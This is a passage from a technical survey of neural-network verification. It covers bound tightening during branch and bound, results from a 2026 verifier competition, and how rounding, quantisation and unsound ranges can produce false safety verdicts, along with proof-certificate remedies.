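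LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α,β-CROWN, on 11 benchmarks. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five, equal on four and slightly looser on two. Without a GPU, Luna was faster on every benchmark. On ACAS Xu, it took 1.4 seconds per problem instead of 6.2, and its bounds were about 2% narrower. On a GPU, Luna was typically two to three times as fast. Because Luna is written in C++, other C++ verifiers, such as Marabou, can call it directly.

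### New ranges after each split

When a search fixes a ReLU, it adds a condition that can tighten the ranges of other neurons. In the running example, splitting the undecided ReLU gives two cases:

| Upper bound for f | Case a < 0 | Case a ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals computed once | 5 | 7 |
| Plain intervals after narrowing x2 to [0, 2/3] | 5 | 5.67 |
| Linear expression 3x1 + x2 on the original inputs | – | 4 |
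| Linear expression after narrowing x2 | – | 3.67 |

In the first case, f ≤ 6 follows immediately. In the second, plain intervals are enough to prove the property only with the narrower range for x2 that the contractor found earlier, while the linear expression is enough even on the original inputs.

Branch and bound repeats this step until it has proved every case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm, which keeps a queue of subproblems. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue, computes a bound, and discards the subproblem if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks an undecided ReLU and adds both cases to the queue. Some tools split the input region instead, which also shrinks the ranges. In the running example, cutting the square at x2 = 0.5 gives plain-interval bounds of 5 and 5.5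 for the two halves, so a single cut proves f ≤ 6.

Computing bounds for every subproblem takes time, so skipping some of these computations can speed up verification. Ren and colleagues observed that bounds almost always improve from one split to the next along a branch of the search. Their tool therefore fixes several ReLUs at once and then searches for the point at which the bound first proves the property. On 500 image-classification problems, this reduced average verification time by 17–30%.

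Marabou also combines case splits with bound analysis. After a split, tighter ranges may fix other ReLUs as active or inactive, or a range may become empty, which shows that the case is impossible. Either way, the solver has fewer combinations left to try.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice existing verifiers, including leading ones, compute ranges for hidden neurons at the start and keep them fixed, using each new split only to improve the output bound. In its example of a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, repeating the full analysis can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify instead stores each neuron's linear bounds and re-evaluates them on a smaller input box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

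It finds the smaller box by using linear bounds as constraints. Suppose the property is f ≤ 5.5, which the bound of 5.8 fails to prove:

1. Since f ≤ 1.8x1 + 2.8x2 + 1.2, a counterexample must satisfy 1.8x1 + 2.8x2 > 4.3.
2. Both inputs are at most 1, so this requires x1 > 0.83 and x2 > 0.89.
3. In the remaining corner, 2x1 − 3x2 is negative, so the first ReLU is always inactive. Hence f = x1 + 4x2, which is at most 5.

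This proves the property without splitting the ReLU. A condition from a split, such as 2x1 − 3x2 ≥ 0, can shrink the box in the same way, much as contractors do when ESBMC verifies C programs.

Zhou and colleagues call this *relaxed clipping*. *Complete clipping* uses the constraint directly to optimise the bounds of individual neurons, instead of enclosing the remaining region in a box. The table compares both with α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks that the tool solves by splitting inputs. In these results, relaxed clipping also changes the order of steps so that each subproblem is clipped after the split.

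| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million | 2.56 million | 1.53 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142 million | 66 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.44 million | 2.30 million | 2.14 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

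Solving fewer subproblems does not always take less time. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but reduced the time by only 27%, and on nn4sys the extra work made verification much slower. The paper labels the α,β-CROWN results as coming from the 2024 competition, so hardware differences may affect the times without clipping.

Complete clipping was more valuable on harder problems. One task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large region. α,β-CROWN finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping, but did not finish within the three-day limit with relaxed clipping or without clipping. The gains on image classifiers were smaller. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, clipping raised the number of verified problems from 119 to 126.

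### Why fixed `assume` statements give less

In a model checker, the constraint `assume(b >= 0 && b <= 5)` holds in every case but isn't always the tightest one possible. When the solver tries a ≥ 0, for example, the largest possible value of b drops to 11/3. The solver never reruns the interval analysis, so the formula still contains b ≤ 5, and the solver has to derive any tighter bound from the network's arithmetic.

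One could recover part of the benefit by inserting stronger statements than plain ranges. For the running example, two such statements are:

```c
assume(5*ra <= 2*a + 6);
assume(a < 0 || 3*b <= 11);
```

The first is the upper line of the ReLU, which still relates a to ra after a split. The second gives b a tighter range in one of the two cases. Both are valid in real arithmetic, though code that rounds would need a safety margin. For a network with 300 ReLUs, two interval passes per ReLU would require about as much computation as 1,200 ordinary runs, which is practical. However, the extra multiplications and comparisons might slow the solver down more than they help.

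A user can split the input region without any new kind of statement, by running Frama-C on each part and giving the model checker a separate program for each. This suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, much better than an image classifier, where halving the range of one pixel among hundreds changes little.

A solver can also recompute bounds itself. NeuralSAT has the architecture of an SMT solver and learns from contradictions, but it checks partial assignments with an analysis designed for neural networks. So the limitation comes from giving the solver the ranges only once, not from SMT-style search.

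### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition for network verifiers shows how far these methods go on larger problems. Its regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. These are results that Ladner and colleagues report for six of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Approach | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds with splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
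| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, linear bounds, integer programming and splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with network bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| Agate | Plain intervals with input splitting | 254 | 0 | 0 |

Vibecheck came second although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

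SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that splitting matters mainly for proofs. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks.

Agate is the closest test of plain intervals in this competition, but its result gives little evidence of their limits because it was an early implementation and lost points for invalid counterexamples caused by a late bug. Its 254 proofs do show that a tool can use intervals to prove some competition problems when it recomputes them on smaller and smaller regions.

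Some problems remain too hard for the winner, α,β-CROWN. One of the benchmarks draws on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 timed out, including 14% of those for one network.

### Whether plain intervals are enough for network code

Sena and colleagues left open whether methods richer than plain intervals would help with network code. Their argument that intervals suffice because such code contains no loops shows only that widening is unnecessary. Intervals lose the dependency between neurons even in straight-line code, as the range [0, 7] in the running example shows.

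Plain intervals may still be a reasonable choice in their setting. The Iris network has only one hidden layer and the Vocalic network has two, and intervals are exact for the first layer's sums. Badilla and colleagues found that even cruder bounds worked well on shallow networks. Plain intervals are also easy to compute in the network's own arithmetic, and with clipped low-precision integers they can be tighter than linear bounds. Moderately narrower ranges may not matter much to a bit-vector solver, since a range has to shrink by about half to save one bit.

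Looser ranges are hardest to justify for deep ReLU networks, where a tighter range can fix a ReLU as active or inactive and remove a branch. The semidefinite bounds show how much the ranges in the last layers of ACAS Xu can be tightened, and the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues show how much solving time depends on undecided ReLUs. But these results come from tools for real-valued networks, so they do not show that a model checker would gain as much from the same bounds.

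A direct test would run one model checker on the same C programs with ranges from plain intervals, linear bounds and linear programming. It should include deeper networks than Iris and Vocalic, count the undecided ReLUs, and add the time spent computing bounds to the solver's time. If linear bounds decided many more ReLUs and reduced the total time, that would count against plain intervals. If the numbers of undecided ReLUs were similar, or the solver saved less time than the bounds took to compute, that would support Sena and colleagues. The test should also try plain intervals with the input region divided, because they might match the other two methods on networks with few inputs.

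## When a range is wrong and the verdict with it

If a range is too narrow, a tool can report a falsifiable property as safe without giving any warning. A range that is too wide only makes verification slower.

An unsound `assume` can hide a counterexample but cannot create one, because it only removes executions. Deleting a branch because of an unsound range can hide or create counterexamples. If b can be negative, replacing ReLU(b) with b makes the program produce outputs that the network never produces, and some of these might violate a property that the network satisfies.

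### A proof about no executions

Sena and colleagues use the running example to show that quantisation can break a property. The requirement is f ≥ 2.7, and the only allowed input is (0.749, 0.498). Their fixed-point format has 4 integer bits and 6 fractional bits, so all numbers are multiples of 1/64. Cutting off the inputs' remaining digits gives:

| | Real numbers | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
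| x1 | 0.749 | 47/64 = 0.734375 |
| x2 | 0.498 | 31/64 = 0.484375 |
| a = 2x1 − 3x2 | 0.004 | 1/64 = 0.015625 |
| b = x1 + 4x2 | 2.741 | 171/64 = 2.671875 |
| f | 2.745 | 172/64 = 2.6875 |

The real-valued network satisfies the requirement, but the fixed-point network violates it. (The paper prints 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) The verdict also depends on the rounding rule. Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple of 1/64 gives 48/64 and 32/64, so f is 2.75, which satisfies the requirement.

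Suppose a tool computes the range of f in real arithmetic, [2.745, 2.745], and assumes it in the fixed-point program. The program has only one execution, in which f is 2.6875, so the `assume` discards that execution. The assertion then holds vacuously, because no executions remain.

An unsound range can also do its damage while leaving some executions in place. Let x1 range over [0.749, 0.76] and x2 over [0.498, 0.51]. In real arithmetic, b lies in [2.741, 2.8] and f never falls below 2.745. After truncation, the fixed-point network receives only four different inputs:

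| x1 and x2 in 64ths | b | f | f ≥ 2.7 | b in [2.741, 2.8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 31 | 2.6719 | 2.6875 | no | no |
| 47, 32 | 2.7344 | 2.7344 | yes | no |
| 48, 31 | 2.6875 | 2.7344 | yes | no |
| 48, 32 | 2.75 | 2.75 | yes | yes |

The assumption that b stays within its real-valued range rules out every row but the last, so the tool reports the network as safe. A test for vacuous proofs would not detect the problem, because one execution still satisfies the assumption.

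### How ranges become unsound

A mismatch between the arithmetic of the analysis and that of the program is only one possible cause. Three others can occur even when both use fixed-point numbers:

- A tool may round an endpoint inward. In the small region above, the fixed-point range of a is [−0.03125, 0.046875]. Printed with two decimals it becomes [−0.03, 0.05], which excludes the reachable value −0.03125.
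- A sum may overflow. With only 3 integer bits, the largest representable number is just below 4, so at x1 = x2 = 1 the sum b = 5 wraps around to −3 and its ReLU outputs 0. The range [0, 5], which ignores wraparound, excludes this execution and so hides the overflow.
- A tool may substitute lookup tables after it has computed the ranges, which then make no allowance for the table error.

An endpoint can easily move inward. For example, Song and colleagues limit two of the ACAS Xu inputs to ±3.141592, presumably meaning ±π, which is about ±3.14159265. The proof then leaves out a tiny range of angles at each end.

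QNNVerifier computes its ranges before it inserts fixed-point operations and tables, and Song and colleagues mention no margin to compensate. Sena and colleagues prepare the code before computing ranges, which avoids the problem if Frama-C and ESBMC interpret it the same way. They don't describe a margin either, but they warn users in a footnote to check that rounding the constants in `assume` statements does not break the intended condition.

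Sena and colleagues ran ESBMC with the option `-fixedbv`, which makes it treat `float` variables as fixed-point numbers, whereas Frama-C treats them as floating-point numbers. Frama-C would therefore compute the range of any variable still declared as `float` in a different arithmetic from the one ESBMC uses. This mismatch could cause an error, but it doesn't show that any published verdict is wrong. Comparing the verdicts with and without ranges would be a simple check. Sena and colleagues tabulate verdicts for different table resolutions and code layouts, but for ranges they report only running times.

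### Verdicts from 6 to 32 bits

The same property can have different correct verdicts at different word lengths, so ranges computed for one word length are not safe to reuse at another. Sena and colleagues checked their 27 Iris properties at every length from 6 to 32 bits, and their 25 Vocalic properties from 7 to 32 bits. Ten Iris properties and seven Vocalic ones were safe at some lengths and falsifiable at others. These are some of them, where the percentage or number gives the size of the input box:

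| Property | Safe at (bits) | Falsifiable at (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa, 40% | 6, 7, 9–32 | 8 |
| Iris setosa, 50% | 6, 7, 32 | 8–31 |
| Iris versicolor, 40% | 6, 8, 12–32 | 7, 9–11 |
| Iris virginica, 50% | 6 | 7–32 |
| Vowel "A", 20 | 7–13 | 14–32, except for timeouts at 17 and 20 |
| Vowel "I", 20 | 8 | 7, 9, 11–32 (timeout at 10) |
| Vowel "U", 20 | 7, 8, 10, 12–32 | 9, 11 |

Sena and colleagues explain that these properties are close to the point where robustness fails, so a small change in the arithmetic can make them hold or fail. Most verdicts stop changing at about 12 bits for Iris and 14 for Vocalic.

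All 27 Iris properties are safe at 6 bits, but this does not justify deploying the 6-bit network. Its format has no fractional bits, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the conversion truncates, every input below 1 becomes 0, and the network would be robust only because different inputs would produce the same output.

For the setosa property with the largest box, ESBMC found counterexamples at 24 consecutive word lengths and then declared the property safe at 32 bits, which is odd because the arithmetic hardly differs from that at 31. The change may be real, since a tiny difference can move a pre-activation to the next row of its lookup table. It would be worth running the 31-bit counterexample on the 32-bit network, because if the network still misclassified it, the 32-bit verdict would be false.

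Overflow may also cause errors at short word lengths. The Vocalic network needs at least 7 integer bits, but when Sena and colleagues discuss its 8-bit counterexamples, they give a format with 4 integer and 4 fractional bits as an example.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

Rounding errors in 32-bit floating point are much smaller than 1/64, but they can still invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They trained small image classifiers to be robust and verified them with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. In theory MIPVerify gives exact answers for the real-valued network, although its solver computes in 64-bit floating point. The attack has three steps:

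1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image that comes closest to a different classification.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels of that variation, until the running network misclassifies it.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. With the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases, and with each of the others in 8 to 18.

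Loose bounds offer some accidental protection. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones. To mislead CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to construct their own network. They set one neuron's bias so that its largest possible pre-activation is exactly 0. CROWN proves that the neuron never activates, so its output, which is the score of the first class, is always 0, below the second class's constant score of 10^(−7). In floating point, rounding raises the pre-activation enough to give the first class the higher score. This worked with all five implementations. This error matters most for range analysis because one slightly wrong endpoint fixes a ReLU in the wrong state.

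*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that, for some unaltered test images, its attack finds a misclassified input within the radius a verifier had certified.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much floating-point rounding matters for ordinary networks. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It multiplies the size of the permitted change by a Lipschitz constant, and certifies an image if the result is smaller than the winning class's lead. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10^(−8) and 2 × 10^(−6), and found none at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

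Murray then altered the weights to add 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values make rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found a misclassified image within the radius. With the same alteration, the search refuted 204 certificates on clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10.

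For a normally trained 32-bit network, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof that has some margin. A buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on this. Murray describes work by Szász and colleagues, who build backdoors that activate only under a particular order of summation or numerical precision. A range computed for one order of summation may therefore not hold on hardware that uses another.

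Current verifiers can also give wrong answers without any attack on the network. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot tested several tools on nine networks that encode logical formulas. They turned off the tools' quick searches for counterexamples so that each verdict came from the verifier itself. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each declared two falsifiable properties safe. With those searches on, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full benchmark in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but the experiment does not rule out other bugs.

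### Making the ranges cover rounding

The most direct remedy is to compute the ranges on the exact program that the model checker will verify. In the small region above, an analysis of the fixed-point program gives b the range [171/64, 176/64], which includes the violation. The analysis has to handle the code that implements fixed-point operations, and the user has to repeat it whenever the word length or a table changes. This extra work is usually acceptable because interval analysis takes little time compared with solving.

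If the ranges come from real arithmetic, the tool can widen them. Truncation lowers each input in the example by less than 1/64, so b can fall by less than (1 + 4)/64, or about 0.078. Lowering the endpoint from 2.741 to 2.662 covers every value in the table. In deeper layers, the margin accumulates as table error does, and the tool can decide fewer ReLUs from the wider ranges. A modest margin cannot cover an overflow, because an overflow moves a value by the full width of the format.

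For floating-point networks, the standard method is outward rounding, in which the analysis rounds the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up after each operation. Suppose that p is at least l1 and q is at least l2. The network computes p + q rounded to the nearest floating-point number. This is at least l1 + l2 rounded to nearest, which is at least l1 + l2 rounded down. The same argument works for the upper endpoint and for multiplication, so the range covers both the exact result and the network's rounded one.

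This argument requires the analysis and the network to perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. A 64-bit analysis with outward rounding does not by itself cover a 32-bit network, whose rounding errors are much larger. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to.

Murray measured what 32-bit soundness costs. The table gives the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and a tool certifies as robust. Murray's own method adds a bound on the rounding error to the Lipschitz check. The other tool is GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly:

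| Dataset | Murray's method, real arithmetic | With 32-bit rounding | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | With most 32-bit rounding | As shipped for 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 41.3 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

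The two methods allow different sets of changes to an image, so each is best compared with its own result in real arithmetic. GPUPoly loses more certificates because it adds an error term to every product, and these terms accumulate with the width and depth of the network, whereas Murray's method adds a single term to the final comparison. When made sound, both methods kept all their certificates for 64-bit networks but could certify nothing for 16-bit networks. GPUPoly's results suggest that range analysis could have the same difficulty, since it also has to round at every operation.

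Outward rounding can also be slow. PyRAT supports it only on the CPU, where it has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode. In the tests by Tsao and Talbot, this version finished one of nine problems within five minutes. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on a GPU and made no mistakes, but it finished only two.

Running a fast analysis first and repeating only the promising cases with outward rounding can reduce computation time. Xie and Alanwar do this for their recurrent networks. If the ordinary 64-bit bound clearly fails to prove a property, they count the case as unproved and skip the slower calculation. They also measure the error of library functions on their machine and widen the results by twice as many floating-point steps as that error requires. Before accepting any results, they check that the processor rounds basic operations correctly and does not replace very small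 numbers with zero.

Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding error by quantising the network. If all activations are multiples of s0, all weights are multiples of s1, and all biases are multiples of s0·s1, then every exact weighted sum is also a multiple of s0·s1. As long as the computed sum is off by less than half of s0·s1, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Different implementations then produce the same values, and the verifier can reason about those values. But the user has to train and deploy a quantised network.

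### Checking a range before assuming it

A model checker can test a range with the same tools that it uses for the property. In the fixed-point program, one extra line is enough:

```c
assert(b >= lo && b <= hi);
assume(b >= lo && b <= hi);
```

The assertion for the range [2.741, 2.8] fails on the input (47/64, 31/64), which exposes the error. If all such assertions hold, the ranges are sound for this program, whatever tool produced them. With 3 integer bits, the same check would catch the overflow at (1, 1).

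Proving the assertion for a neuron in a deep layer could take as long as proving the property. For plain intervals, the user can instead check each neuron separately, with a small program that lets the neuron's inputs take any values within the previous layer's ranges and asserts the range of its output. If every check succeeds, all the ranges are sound by induction over the layers. None of these programs contains an earlier ReLU, so the solver never has to consider combinations of branches. A network with 300 ReLUs needs 300 checks, which can run in parallel. The multiplications may still make each check slow if a neuron has many inputs.

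Linear bounds usually fail local checks of this kind even when they are sound, because their ranges depend on relations between neurons. A program that gives each input an arbitrary value loses these relations.

Some cheaper tests can find errors but cannot prove that there are none:

- Replace the final assertion with `assert(0)`. If the tool reports this as safe, no execution reaches the end, so any proof of the original property would be vacuous.
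- Run the program on a few thousand allowed inputs and check each variable against its range. One value outside its range proves that the range is unsound.
- Verify a few small properties with and without the ranges. A property that is safe only with them points to an unsound range.

In the four-input example, the first test passes, but the second reveals the error as soon as it runs on any of the three discarded inputs. In a large network, an unsound range may exclude so few inputs that random runs miss them.

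Sena and colleagues replayed counterexamples on the original network, which is quick and catches false alarms. This check cannot detect unsound `assume` statements, because they remove the counterexamples it would replay.

### Proofs for bounds

A verifier can also output a proof of its answer for a much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that this is easy when the property does not hold, because running the network on the counterexample is enough. A safe verdict needs a proof tree that follows the verifier's case splits and shows that each case is impossible.

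Where only linear constraints remain, the proof can be a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The linear bound from the last section, which proves f ≤ 6 on the unit square, shows how this works:

1. Adding 2 times x1 ≤ 1 and 3 times x2 ≥ 0 proves a = 2x1 − 3x2 ≤ 2. In the same way, x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1 prove a ≥ −3.
2. These two bounds justify the ReLU's upper line, ra ≤ 0.4a + 1.2. Since b cannot be negative, rb = b.
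3. Substituting the sums gives f ≤ 1.8x1 + 2.8x2 + 1.2. Adding 1.8 times x1 ≤ 1 and 2.8 times x2 ≤ 1 proves f ≤ 5.8, which contradicts f > 6.

Finding the multipliers may require a complex solver, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. The first two steps are bound-tightening lemmas, which use one proved bound to justify another through the ReLU. Each lemma has its own certificate, so a checker will catch any error in a range before the rest of the proof relies on it.

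The checker must avoid rounding errors of its own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the development of the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, which is designed to avoid floating-point imprecision. It adds that the approach makes sense only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

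Two papers from December 2025 use exact fractions. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*, every step that tightens a bound produces its own certificate. A certificate needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers to show that a case with d variables is impossible. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that checking takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. It gives a worked example but makes no performance claims, so the checking time on large networks remains to be measured.

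Exact arithmetic can be slow when a tool uses it for the main calculation rather than only for checking. The certifier that Murray attacked comes from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Murray reports that its exact calculation of bounds for the CIFAR-10 network's weight matrices takes tens of hours. A 64-bit version that tracks its rounding error takes 19.5 seconds and gives nearly identical bounds. Murray proved the underlying theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

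*TorchLean* (2026) puts the network and its verification in one system, the proof assistant Lean. The user defines a network once, and the same computation graph is used to run it, compute its bounds and check certificates. This avoids translating between two descriptions of the network, which can introduce mismatches. The system includes a sound core for interval propagation and a checker for CROWN-style linear bounds.

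A correct proof can still be about the wrong network. The certifier in Murray's experiments had a machine-checked proof and made no arithmetic errors, but its theorem was about real numbers. Similarly, if an unsound `assume` removes every counterexample, the solver's formula has no solution, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof. Catching the mistake requires a proof that includes a certificate for each range, stated for the arithmetic of the program that will run.
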